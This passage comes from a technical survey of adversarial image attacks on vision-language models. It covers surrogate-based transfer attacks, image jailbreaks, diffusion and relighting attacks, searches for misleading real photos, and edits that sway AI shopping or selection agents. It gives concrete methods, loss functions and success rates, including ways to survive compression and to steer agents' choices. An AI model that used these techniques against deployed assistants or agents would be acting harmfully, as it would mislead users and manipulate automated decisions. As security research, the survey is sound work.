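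VISTA has two versions. VISTA-Proxy queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, and does not query the victim until the final test. VISTA-Victim queries the victim itself 121 times per image, once about the intact photograph and three times about each of 40 partly covered copies. The researchers tested both versions on 100 pairs of images at 16/255, with the same 0.3 threshold as Li and colleagues, and compared them with M-Attack and a related method, FOA-Attack.

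| Attack | Queries to the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The paper's headline figure, 97% on GPT-5, is only one point above M-Attack, well within the margin of error. The important result is on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where VISTA-Victim reached 70% and M-Attack only 9%. Without the step that finds the sensitive regions, VISTA-Victim's rate on Claude fell to 19%. Querying the victim model added only 4 to 6 points over VISTA-Proxy, so an attacker who never contacts the victim can get most of the benefit.

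Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also measured how much their success rates depend on the success threshold. On GPT-5, VISTA-Victim's rate fell from 97% at a threshold of 0.3 to 69% at 0.5 and 28% at 0.8. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 70% to 31% and then to 7%. The lenient 0.3 threshold still matches human judgement fairly well. Three annotators rated 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results without seeing the automatic ratings, and their majority verdict agreed with those ratings in 93.7% of cases. The annotators accepted these answers as matching the target's meaning, though few would pass as a close description of it.

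The paper's figures for smaller budgets need confirmation. At 4/255, it gives VISTA-Victim success rates of 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 8/255, the rates are 82% on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li and colleagues had already published the same five numbers for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the attacks and models differ, five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

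### A large study that found almost no transfer

Before these attacks appeared, a much larger experiment had suggested the opposite. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. The researchers wanted a single image that would work for many different requests and on models it had not been computed for.

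They did not use a target image. They took a set of requests, each with a written response, and used gradient descent to find an image that made the model likely to produce those responses. The loss was

L(image) = − Σ log p(response | request, image)

where the sum runs over all the requests and all the models under attack. The gradient therefore passed through the whole VLM, including the language model and the connector, which is the small network that feeds the encoder's output into it. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then rated whether the answers were of the kind the attacker wanted.

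The researchers always found an image that worked on the model they attacked, usually within 500 steps. They attacked 30 models one at a time, varying the encoder, the language model, the starting image and the set of requests, and no image transferred to another model, even one with the same encoder. Images computed on eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps to find as images for a single model, but they did not work on any model outside the group.

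The researchers found transfer only between models that were almost copies of each other. When two models started from identical weights and one received some additional training data, an image computed for one raised the rating on the other from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image computed for a model after one pass through its training data also lost its effect as training continued. After three passes the rating was about 40%, close to the model's 30% without an attack. Images did not transfer to a model that differed only in having its connector trained separately first.

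Transfer became strong only when the researchers attacked eight near-copies of the victim together, and even then it failed on the model with the separately trained connector. An outsider attacking GPT-6 would not have such near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable images, and said a different way of computing them might have changed the result.

They suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values with 256 possible settings each, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million images. A well-known text attack, which does transfer between language models, chooses only 20 tokens. With so many images available, gradient descent can always find one that exploits details specific to the models it is optimized against, even when there are eight of them. This is consistent with the overfitting that Li and colleagues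 saw when they compared whole images.

### Why the goal decides whether noise transfers

The two sets of results conflict only if both attacks have the same goal. M-Attack changes what the model detects in an image, and the model then describes that content as usual. The attacker only needs to move the image's vector roughly to that of an ordinary photograph of the target. Many nearby vectors would work, and many different captions count as a success.

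A jailbreak has to change how the model behaves, so the attacker has to find vectors that have an unusual effect on one particular language model through one particular connector. An ordinary photograph cannot serve as the target, because correctly recognizing a boat does not make a model ignore its training. The need for such specific vectors would explain why a shared encoder did not help Schaeffer and colleagues, and why a separately trained connector was enough to stop the attack.

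Forcing an exact output is even harder because every token has to be right, while a caption can lose several words and still describe a boat. If noise gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance of being correct once the earlier ones are, the probability of getting the whole text is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Comparing these studies alone cannot prove that the attack's goal explains their different success rates, because the studies also computed noise differently and attacked different models. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the attack the same and change only what counts as success. VISTA's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 97% to 28% on the same images when the required similarity rose. GPT-4o's captions for M-Attack's images matched at least one keyword six times as often as they matched all of them. When Chen and colleagues required exact outputs, as the previous section mentioned,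 two existing transfer attacks had a success rate of 0%.

Getting a shopping agent to choose a particular seller's product is intermediate in difficulty, because the agent has to take a specific action but usually has only a few products to choose from. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* reports a success rate of 65.8% on GPT-4o at 8/255. Its attack also changes the product's description, so the figure is not directly comparable with the captioning results. Qian and Kang report lower rates of 35% to 41% on three closed models, and their attacker also had to know the page layout. Both figures may include some choices the attack did not cause, since an agent will sometimes choose the attacker's product without any attack.

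### Pixel attacks that rely only on queries

An attacker without surrogate models can learn only from the victim model's answers. The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time and measure how the score changes. For a 224 × 224 colour image, each estimate takes 150,529 queries, one for the original image and one for each value. At one query per second, a single step takes about 42 hours.

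Testing random directions instead of single pixel values reduces the number. If the attacker combines the score changes from q small random patterns, the gradient estimate for an image with d values has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of about

√(q/d)

when q is much smaller than d. With the 121 queries that VISTA-Victim uses, an attacker could try 120 random patterns and would reach a similarity of about 0.03. That is enough to make some progress, but only over a great many steps. A similarity of 0.5 would need about 37,600 patterns per step. Attackers can lower these numbers by restricting the noise to coarser patterns, at the cost of excluding much of the noise that might work.

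| Use of the victim | Queries per image | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| None (M-Attack, VISTA-Proxy) | 0 | – |
| Finding sensitive regions (VISTA-Victim) | 121 | A rough map, with gradients from surrogates |
| Random patterns | 121 for each step | A gradient estimate with similarity of about 0.03 |
| One pixel value at a time | 150,529 for each step | A nearly complete gradient, if the scores are exact |

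The calculation also assumes an exact score, which a text answer does not provide. A slight change to the image often leaves the answer the same, and random sampling can change the wording even for an unchanged image. The attacker then needs larger changes or repeated queries to separate the effect of the perturbation from chance.

Grosse and colleagues' list of eleven published black-box attacks gives a more favourable picture, since ten of them needed no more than about 1,000 queries. But those attacks did not have to steer a closed VLM's free text towards a chosen description. There is little evidence on that task, and M-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and VISTA were not compared with any attack that uses queries alone. The closest to such an attack is a version of AttackVLM that creates noise with a surrogate and refines it using the victim model's answers. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, it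 succeeded in 3% of attempts on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pixel noise without a surrogate therefore does look impractical for this task.

### Which part of the claim survives

With a surrogate, an attacker can compute the noise quickly. On one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, M-Attack took 22 seconds per image, and a version of M-Attack-V2 that averaged fewer crops than in the main tests took 24 seconds. The older SSA-CWA took 546 seconds and succeeded far less often. An attacker who only wants a closed model to describe the wrong object can therefore prepare many images in an afternoon and keep those that work. Pixel attacks are practical for that goal, even against GPT-6 Astra, where only about half of the images succeed.

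The claim holds for attackers who need exact words or commands, and for those who want a single image to override a model's training on many requests. It also largely holds when the noise must stay within 4/255, since M-Attack-V2 succeeded in at most 20% of attempts on the three GPT-6 models under that limit. The experiments sent the altered files directly to the models' public interfaces, so the success rates do not account for any loss from a platform's compression or from a camera.

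## Experiments with generated, relit and weather-altered images

M-Attack and its successors succeed most often at perturbation budgets where people can see the noise. Several teams have therefore tried to hide the change in the picture's content, using an image generator to redraw the photograph so that it misleads the model but still looks like an ordinary picture. The best of these attacks mislead closed models about as often as noise does, and they also begin with gradients that the attacker computes on an open model.

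### How a diffusion model can carry an attack

A diffusion model usually starts from pure noise, but to alter an existing photograph x₀, the attacker adds only part of the noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. At ᾱₜ = 0.8, for example, the mixture is 0.89 times the photograph plus 0.45 times the noise. This keeps the layout of the scene but loses much of the fine detail, so the diffusion model has to fill in new detail when it removes the noise.

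The attacker influences that new detail. At each guided step, the attack adds a small change to the half-finished image x:

change = s · ∇cos( f(x), f(target) )

Here f is a surrogate encoder and s sets the strength. The denoising steps after each change remove most of any change that looks like random speckle, but they tend to keep one that could pass for fur, a shadow or the edge of an object. M-Attack maximises the same similarity, but without a diffusion model to filter its changes.

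The cleaning also removes part of what misleads the victim model. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by spreading many small changes over the denoising steps. Making the changes only at the start lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 78.6% to 57.2%, although the images were about equally distorted.

### AdvDiffVLM and the dispute over its images

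AdvDiffVLM, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, guides the denoising with four CLIP encoders. If the similarity changes faster on one encoder than on the others, the attack lowers that encoder's weight so that all four progress at a similar rate. Guidance alone left recognisable features of the target in one part of the picture. A mask spreads these out by restoring patches of the original picture at every step, mostly in the areas that matter for recognising it. The mask made the images look better but slightly weakened the attack.

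AdvDiffVLM was tested on four commercial systems with 100 images, and an attempt counted as a success when the answer included the target's main object. The attack succeeded in 37% of attempts on GPT-4V, 17% on Gemini, 26% on Microsoft's Copilot and 58% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The noise attack chosen for comparison reached 35%, 12%, 25% and 50%. With so few images, these gaps are within the margin of error, so the test does not show that natural-looking changes transfer better. AdvDiffVLM was faster, taking 139 seconds per image compared with 732, but M-Attack, a newer noise attack, takes 22 seconds.

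AdvDiffVLM also does poorly on later models. Yao and colleagues measured success rates of 13.1% on GPT-5, 14.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13.0% on Grok-4 and 4.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Researchers disagree about whether AdvDiffVLM's images look natural. Guo and colleagues relied on automatic scores, including LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. A lower LPIPS means a closer match. AdvDiffVLM scored 0.293, almost the same as the best noise attack at 0.299. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks*, object that the target often remains easy to see. In their example, the attack is meant to make a model report a motorcycle, and a motorcycle is visible in the altered image. They also criticise two older diffusion attacks. They say that AdvDiffuser degrades the image by changing it at every step, and that ACA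 makes early changes whose errors accumulate until the content differs substantially from the original.

Yao and colleagues, by contrast, call AdvDiffVLM's changes imperceptible. Both papers base their judgement on a few selected examples, and each proposes a rival method. If Xia and colleagues are right that the motorcycle is visible, the problem is more serious than poor image quality, because a model that reports the motorcycle has described the picture correctly. The image would then not count as a successful attack under any definition that relies on human judgement.

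### Does hiding the target in noise protect it from filters?

Xia and colleagues' Adversarial-Guided Diffusion (AGD) guides only the last few denoising steps. Little noise remains by then, so the result stays close to the photograph. Its LPIPS was 0.11 in their main test, compared with 0.37 for AdvDiffVLM. To compensate for guiding so few steps, AGD searches repeatedly for a good direction within each one. Without the repeated search, its success rate on the open model BLIP-2 fell from 89.4% to 38.9%.

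Xia and colleagues also give a reason why AGD's images should survive filtering. Every image combines low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, with high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Pixel perturbations tend to concentrate in the high frequencies, so a slight blur can remove much of the attack and keep the scene. AGD adds the target's information to a diffusion model's noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. The researchers conclude that the information also spreads over all frequencies, and that a blur therefore cannot easily remove it.

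On BLIP-2, JPEG compression reduced AGD's success rate only slightly, from 89.4% to 87.6%, but reduced the rate for AttackVLM's image-matching version from 87.9% to 25.6%.

The argument has a gap, because adding a signal to noise does not give the signal the noise's mix of frequencies. Xia and colleagues point out that a filter acts on each component separately. It would therefore still remove any high-frequency part of the target signal. AGD's signal may well contain more low frequencies than ordinary noise attacks, since denoising favours coherent shapes, but the researchers infer this from the signal's survival and do not measure it. The advantage also does not extend to every diffusion attack. In Yao and colleagues' tests on GPT-5, JPEG compression lowered the result of their own method by 13.7 points and that of FOA-Attack, which adds noise, by 13.9.

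AGD was tested only on open models. It succeeded in 95.4% of attempts on UniDiffuser and 88.0% on MiniGPT-4, but only 41.8% on LLaVA-1.5 and 30.5% on Qwen2-VL, so its high rates may not carry over to closed models. Success rates also depend heavily on the test. Guo and colleagues report that AdvDiffVLM succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on LLaVA-1.5, while Xia and colleagues report 36.4% for the same attack on LLaVA-1.5. The two teams used different images and targets, and perhaps different sizes of the model, and the 55-point gap shows that rates from different papers cannot be compared directly.

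### Progressive Semantic Infusion on closed models

Yao and colleagues' method, Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), starts with the most prominent object in the target image and gradually expands to the whole target. At each step, it finds a region of the source photograph that already resembles the current part of the target and changes that region. When the source shows shoes and the target shows a giraffe, PSI strengthens giraffe-like patterns on the shoes, whereas M-Attack also spreads them over the background. To keep the result close to the source, PSI records the noise needed to rebuild the original photograph and reuses it during denoising.

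The team used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and the same lenient 0.3 threshold as Li and colleagues. They also counted how many successes had no term in the model's description, such as "overlay" or "artifact", that would alert a user. M-Attack's budget in this comparison was 16/255.

| Victim | PSI | PSI without warnings | M-Attack | M-Attack without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.8% | 73.8% | 54.5% |
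| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Grok-4 | 81.4% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.8% | 15.2% | 12.4% | 9.8% |

PSI leads on every model, by 3.5 to 9.4 points. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to natural appearance. They argue that encoders learn from similar collections of photographs, so they should agree most about images that resemble those photographs. As evidence, they grouped the results of earlier attacks by an automatic naturalness score. Success on GPT-5 rose from 14.7% in the least natural group to 52.3% in the most natural. But these attacks differed greatly in strength. If the weak attacks also tend to produce unnatural images, the pattern would appear even if naturalness had no effect on transfer.

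One experiment removed the components of PSI one at a time. Replacing the diffusion model with ordinary noise at 16/255 lowered success on GPT-5 only from 78.6% to 75.5%, while removing the gradual matching of regions lowered it to 22.8%. Most of the transfer therefore comes from matching regions, which also made M-Attack work. The diffusion model mainly improved the images' appearance. It lowered BRISQUE, an automatic measure of visible distortion, from 51 to 22, and raised the share of successes without warnings from 57.0% to 62.8%.

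Some of the images still have visible faults. PSI needs texture to hide its changes, and Yao and colleagues show a failed example with a smooth source image, where doughnut-like shapes stand out. When they asked models whether PSI's images showed signs of manipulation, GPT-5 flagged 82%, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-4 flagged 85%, and Claude 3.5 flagged none. Common reasons were mismatched perspective, distorted shapes and unclear borders between objects and background. An image can therefore be free of obvious noise and still show an implausible scene.

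### GHOST: making a model report an absent object

AdvDiffVLM, AGD and PSI are all designed to make the victim model describe a chosen target. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) has the narrower goal of making the model answer "Yes" when asked whether the picture contains an object that is not there. In one example, the original photograph shows a banana on a plate. GHOST redraws the stem so that it slightly resembles the edge of a knife, and several models then report a knife.

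GHOST adjusts the photograph's CLIP vector, c, and a diffusion model then redraws the photograph to match the new vector. The attack changes c to minimise a loss with three terms, each for a different aim.

| Aim | Loss term | What the term penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the original | ‖c − c₀‖² | Distance from the photograph's own vector, c₀ |
| Leave the object out | average of cos(c, text vector) | Similarity to captions such as "a photo of a knife" |
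| Make the model report it | −log p("Yes") | A low probability that the victim answers "Yes" |

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms. The last term is 4.6 when the victim gives "Yes" a probability of 1% and 0.22 when the probability is 80%, so raising a low probability greatly reduces the loss. The easiest way to raise it would be to draw a knife, which the second term discourages. GHOST therefore searches for vectors that have little resemblance to a knife according to CLIP but still lead the victim to report one.

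The victim usually has its own image encoder and cannot take a CLIP vector as input, so the researchers trained a small network, the mapper, to convert c into the visual tokens that the victim would compute from the image. Gradients can then pass from the victim's answer through its language model and the mapper to c. Because they bypass the diffusion model, the attack is fast, taking about ten seconds per image on one A100 data-centre graphics card.

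This requires white-box access to the model the attacker uses to compute the image. The mapper is also approximate. When a judge model rated descriptions of photographs, those based on the mapper's tokens scored 76% as high as those based on the real image for Qwen2.5-VL, and 54.5% as high for LLaVA-v1.6. A vector that works during the calculation may therefore fail once the diffusion model turns it into an image. GHOST makes several attempts and counts a success only if the victim reports the object in the finished image and a separate object detector does not find it.

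The main test used ten kinds of object, including knives, vases and boats. For each, the team took the 1,000 photographs without the object that CLIP considered most related to it, and dropped those in which the victim model already reported the object. GHOST succeeded on 29.9% of the remaining photographs with Qwen2.5-VL (2,816 of 9,423), 28.1% with LLaVA-v1.6 and 32.4% with the reasoning model GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Using related scenes probably helped, since a model is more likely to report a nonexistent knife in a kitchen than on a beach. On randomly chosen photographs, GHOST succeeded in about 40% of cases for four of the objects, but only after the researchers allowed larger changes and lowered the confidence it had to reach.

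The images often misled models for which the researchers had not computed them.

| Images computed on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.5% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 50.5% | 42.8% |

These are high rates for an attack that computed its gradients on a single model. They appear to cover only images that had already misled that first model. If so, about 0.299 × 0.665, or 20%, of the photographs that GHOST started from produced an image that misled GPT-4o. That may be enough for an attacker who can choose among many photographs. The researchers screened the original photographs only on the first model, so GPT-4o may have reported the object in some of them before GHOST changed them.

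The result matches the pattern for noise, which transfers well when the attacker changes what a model perceives. But GHOST uses a yes-or-no question that names the object. A model that wrongly answers yes when asked whether a knife is present might not mention one when asked to describe the image.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tried five statements about attributes and relations, such as whether a vase is transparent or a boat is near the shore. Success rates averaged 32.2% and ranged from 15% to 55%. They did not use an object detector here because the statements were not about whether an object was present, so the redrawn pictures may have made some of the statements true, for instance by adding a shore.

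### What people saw in GHOST's images

The claim that GHOST misleads models depends on the object being absent from the images, so the team asked 40 of their peers to check. Each person saw about 100 pictures and answered whether a named object was present. A fifth of the pictures were controls that did contain it. Participants said the object was absent in 89% of their 1,590 answers about images computed on LLaVA and in 86.3% of their 1,607 answers about images computed on Qwen2.5-VL. The 86.3% figure applies to the 66.5% success rate on GPT-4o, because those images were computed on Qwen2.5-VL.

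Some of the remaining answers may be mistakes, since the participants missed the object in 8.8% of their answers about the controls. Others probably concern pictures in which GHOST had drawn something close to the real object. Participants answered "yes" in 13.7% of their answers about Qwen's images. Even if all of those were correct and the sample is representative, about 2,430 of the 2,816 successes would remain, or 26% of the original photographs. Using four object detectors instead of one had a similar effect in a smaller test, where 22.7% of 1,419 attempts still succeeded.

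The main effect is therefore sound, but the check provides little evidence about whether the pictures look real. Volunteers rated 30 GHOST images and 30 ordinary images from the same diffusion model on a scale from 1 (completely unnatural) to 5 (completely natural). The averages were 3.55 and 3.56, so GHOST's images looked about as natural as the model's ordinary ones, but the comparison included no real photographs. Only 58% of the ratings for GHOST's images were 4 or higher. The researchers say they did not aim for perfect realism. An attacker who needs a picture to pass as a photograph would have to select carefully from GHOST's images.

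### Training a model on the misleading images

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also used GHOST's images to correct Qwen2.5-VL. They trained it further on 3,000 pictures. Half were GHOST images with the answer "No", and half were generated pictures that did contain the object, with the answer "Yes". Because both halves were synthetic, the model could not answer correctly just by saying "No" to every generated picture.

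The corrected model's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects, rose from 88.7 to 93.2. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. Its score on general question answering hardly changed, from 89.5 to 89.4, and its captioning score fell slightly, from 72.8 to 71.5. The gain on POPE is probably somewhat too high, because the team trained several versions and kept the one that did best on that same test. All these tests measure mistakes on ordinary pictures, so they do not show whether an attacker could run GHOST again on the corrected model and find new images that work.

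### The access behind a natural appearance

All four attacks used gradients, and the one with the subtlest goal used the most access.

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | Four public CLIP encoders | Open and closed |
| AGD | A public CLIP encoder | Open only |
| PSI | Three public CLIP encoders | Open and closed |
| GHOST | A complete open VLM, through a mapper | Open and closed |

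Like M-Attack, these attacks rely on transfer to attack closed models. Those that generate images need a diffusion model as well, and GHOST also requires training a mapper for each new model. An attacker without surrogate models could not use any of the four as described.

### Changing only the light or the weather

An attacker can also change only the lighting of a scene, as Illumination Transformation Attack and LightD do. A lighting change can alter pixel values greatly and still look ordinary. If evening light halves a pixel value from 200 to 100, the change is more than six times the largest per-pixel change that noise attacks usually allow. People would judge a relit picture by whether shadows, reflections and brightness fit together.

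Relighting also reduces the number of values the attacker must choose. Suppose a program lights the scene with three lamps, each defined by three numbers for position, three for colour and one for brightness. The attacker then has 21 numbers to adjust. Testing them one at a time takes 22 queries, including one for the unchanged scene, compared with 150,529 for the pixel values of a small colour image. An attack of this kind could in principle work without gradients, although an attacker with an open model can also use gradients to choose the lighting.

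The small number of choices also limits the attack. By adjusting twenty-one numbers, an attacker can put a label in shadow or make a white car look yellow, but is unlikely to make a model describe a dog as a boat. Relighting should therefore work better for causing any mistake than for producing a particular answer. Simulated rain has much the same strengths and limits. The attacker can vary the density, length and direction of the streaks, which may hide details or break up outlines. The picture remains plausible only if the scene is outdoors and its surfaces look wet.

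Someone near the camera can attempt a similar change by projecting light, without editing a file. A projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a surface, and bright sunlight weakens its pattern. As with a placed object, the attacker cannot fully control how the pattern looks to the camera. A person nearby would see a patch of coloured light and might wonder where it came from.

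## Experiments with unaltered photographs and edits made without gradients

An unaltered photograph can mislead a VLM. Anyone can take one or find one through an image search, so such photographs fit better than generated images with the claim that natural-looking images are the practical threat. But it is difficult to find a photograph that causes a mistake useful to the attacker.

### Photographs that people find easy and models find hard

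*NaturalBench* (2024) tests VLMs on ordinary photographs with simple questions, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction. Each item combines two similar photographs with two questions. In the yes-or-no items, the answer to the first question is "Yes" for one photograph and "No" for the other, and the answers to the second question are reversed.

The pairing stops a model from scoring well by guessing. In MME, an older benchmark, 97.5% of the questions about whether an artwork is a painting have the answer "Yes", so a model can usually answer them correctly without the image. In NaturalBench, a model that answers from the question alone gives the same answer for both photographs and gets one of them wrong. The strictest score, group accuracy, counts an item only if all four answers are correct. Answering from the question alone therefore scores 0%, and random guessing scores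 (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

The benchmark pairs photographs that models such as CLIP matched with each other's captions. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and two people had to agree on every answer. Three other people and 55 VLMs then answered the questions.

| Test-taker | Single answers correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
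| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.9% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9% | 14.8% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

The newest models in the table date from 2025, and current ones may do better. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) reports that recent Qwen models raised the family's accuracy on a different benchmark, ConBench, from 56.9% to 76.5%.

Group accuracy also overstates how easy the models are to fool, because an attacker usually needs only one wrong answer and each item gives a model four chances to make one. o3 gets 86.1% of single answers right. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 0.861⁴, or 55%, of items, which is almost exactly its group accuracy. Its error rate on single answers is therefore about 14%, compared with 2.5% for people. Even 14% is probably too high for ordinary photographs, since the photographs in this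 test were chosen because they confused CLIP.

Many of the errors come from a bias toward answering "Yes". When the models' decision thresholds were adjusted so that each possible answer appeared twice among the four responses, GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. This adjustment wouldn't work for a real user, who sends one photograph rather than a matched pair. But the gain suggests that GPT-4o often detects the difference between the photographs and still answers "Yes" to both. A false "Yes" is therefore likely to be the easiest error for an attacker to cause.

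### Searching billions of images for false answers

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for false "Yes" answers on a much larger scale. They took 380 kinds of object and searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures in which a model reports an object that is not there. For each object, the search has four steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object but do not contain it.
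2. The program retrieves the 20 images that best match each description, or 1,000 in all.
3. An object detector removes any image that has even a small chance of containing the object. The VLM then answers whether it can see the object in the rest.
4. For every false "Yes", the program retrieves 50 similar images, leaves out near-duplicates and tests those as well.

The last step distinguishes isolated errors from systematic ones. A model that wrongly reports a cello in one picture of sheet music may do the same for dozens of others.

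This version needs only the model's answers. A second version replaces the written descriptions with images generated using gradients through the VLM and the detector, much as in GHOST. It uses these images only as search queries, so it still finds unaltered pictures from the web.

| Model | Misleading images found from descriptions | Found with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 |
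| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 78,500 | 133,800 |

The search without gradients found about 300 images per object for each model, and using gradients roughly doubled that number. Most of the images found without gradients reflect obvious associations. For example, PaliGemma wrongly detected fireboats in pictures that showed only water cannons, and ptarmigans (mountain birds) on empty mountainsides. The search with gradients also found associations that few people would guess, such as one between beads and leopards, where the model detected a leopard in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that beads with a leopard pattern may explain this error.

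The mistakes carried over to seven other VLMs, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. An attacker could therefore search with an open model and hope that the victim model has the same associations, much as in a transfer attack.

### Encoders trained to resist noise

Training a model to resist pixel noise does not necessarily protect it against unaltered photographs. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models, including several CLIP encoders trained this way. One of their tests was ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that ResNet-50, an older kind of classifier, consistently got wrong. People recognise about 90% of them. The noise-resistant encoders reached only 34.17% accuracy, lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2 did best overall.

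This supports the warning by Gilmer and colleagues that hardening a model against noise can make natural images more effective at fooling it. It also shows that photographs selected because they fooled one network can fool quite different ones years later. However, the audit mostly tested encoders with small task-specific parts attached, and it did not test any closed chat models.

Jia and colleagues also generated misleading pictures without gradients. For each of ten animals, they started with 20 written descriptions, had an image generator draw them, and kept and recombined the descriptions whose pictures a classifier most often got wrong. After eight rounds, the classifier misclassified more than 84% of the pictures made from the surviving descriptions, and CLIP correctly identified the animal in only 38.25%. But one description involved green dogs in clothes on a foggy day, so some of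 these pictures would look odd to anyone. The audit's remaining test used misleading written labels.

### From a found failure to an attack

NaturalBench's error rates and DASH's image counts measure how many images cause some mistake, so they are not attack success rates. An attacker needs a particular mistake about an image that suits the attack. A photograph of sheet music that makes a model report a cello harms nobody unless someone gains from that mistake. The image may also be constrained, since a seller's photo has to show the seller's product. The user also has to ask a question that triggers the error, and, as with GHOST, that question may have to name the absent object.

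An attacker adds selection. Suppose that 2% of suitable photographs cause the mistake the attacker wants. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A seller can easily take 100 photographs of the same box from different angles and distances. The calculation assumes that each photograph succeeds or fails independently, which is too optimistic for pictures that differ only slightly. The attacker must also test the photographs on the victim model, or on another model that makes the same mistakes. But the chosen image has no computed noise or edits, so the attacker can truthfully say that it is a real photograph.

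### Letting a model choose the better edit

A seller who cannot find a helpful photograph can improve the presentation of an existing one. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., ICML 2026) studied how much such changes affect a VLM's choices. The four tasks were choosing a product, a house, a hotel and a job candidate. Each task had 100 images, and the job candidates were computer-generated people.

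Their method optimises a written instruction for an image editor rather than optimising the pixels directly. The editor, Google's Nano Banana, first receives a general request to make the subject more appealing without changing what it is. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compares two versions, picks one and explains what would have improved the other. A language model turns this feedback into new instructions for the editor, and the next round starts from the winning version. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed, and its choice counts only if it is the same both times.

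The researchers compared three variants. VFD tests one new version at a time against the current best. CVPO has three judges vote between two candidates and replaces the loser with the best of three new challengers. VTG revises the instruction in response to written criticism, without checking whether the new image beats the old one.

To describe the choices, Cherep and colleagues give each image a utility U, a number for how attractive the model finds it:

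P(a over b) = σ(U(a) − U(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two images of equal utility each win half the time. A seller's photo whose utility is 0.5 below a rival's wins σ(−0.5), or 38%, of comparisons. If better lighting adds 1 to its utility, it wins 62%. In this model, presentation matters most when the two photos are already close in utility. For a photo that starts 3 behind, the same improvement raises the win rate only from 5% to 12%.

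### The effect on nine models and on people

Nine VLMs then chose between images of different items, such as the original photo of one hotel and the optimised photo of another. The table gives the estimated probability that a model chose each kind of image, with CVPO as the optimisation method. The probability would be 50% if the kind of image made no difference.

| Who chose | Original | After one general edit | After optimisation |
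|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 54.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| People | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

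More than half of the gain came from the first edit, which required no feedback from any model. Optimisation added a further 10 to 19 points. Only Gemini 3 Flash had judged the edits, yet they influenced the other eight models about as much as they influenced Gemini, and Qwen3-VL slightly more. A seller could therefore prepare an image with one model and use it against another without first querying the second. CVPO took an average of 17.4 rounds per image. With three judges each comparing the images in both orders, that is more than 100 judgements per image, plus those needed to choose among the challengers.

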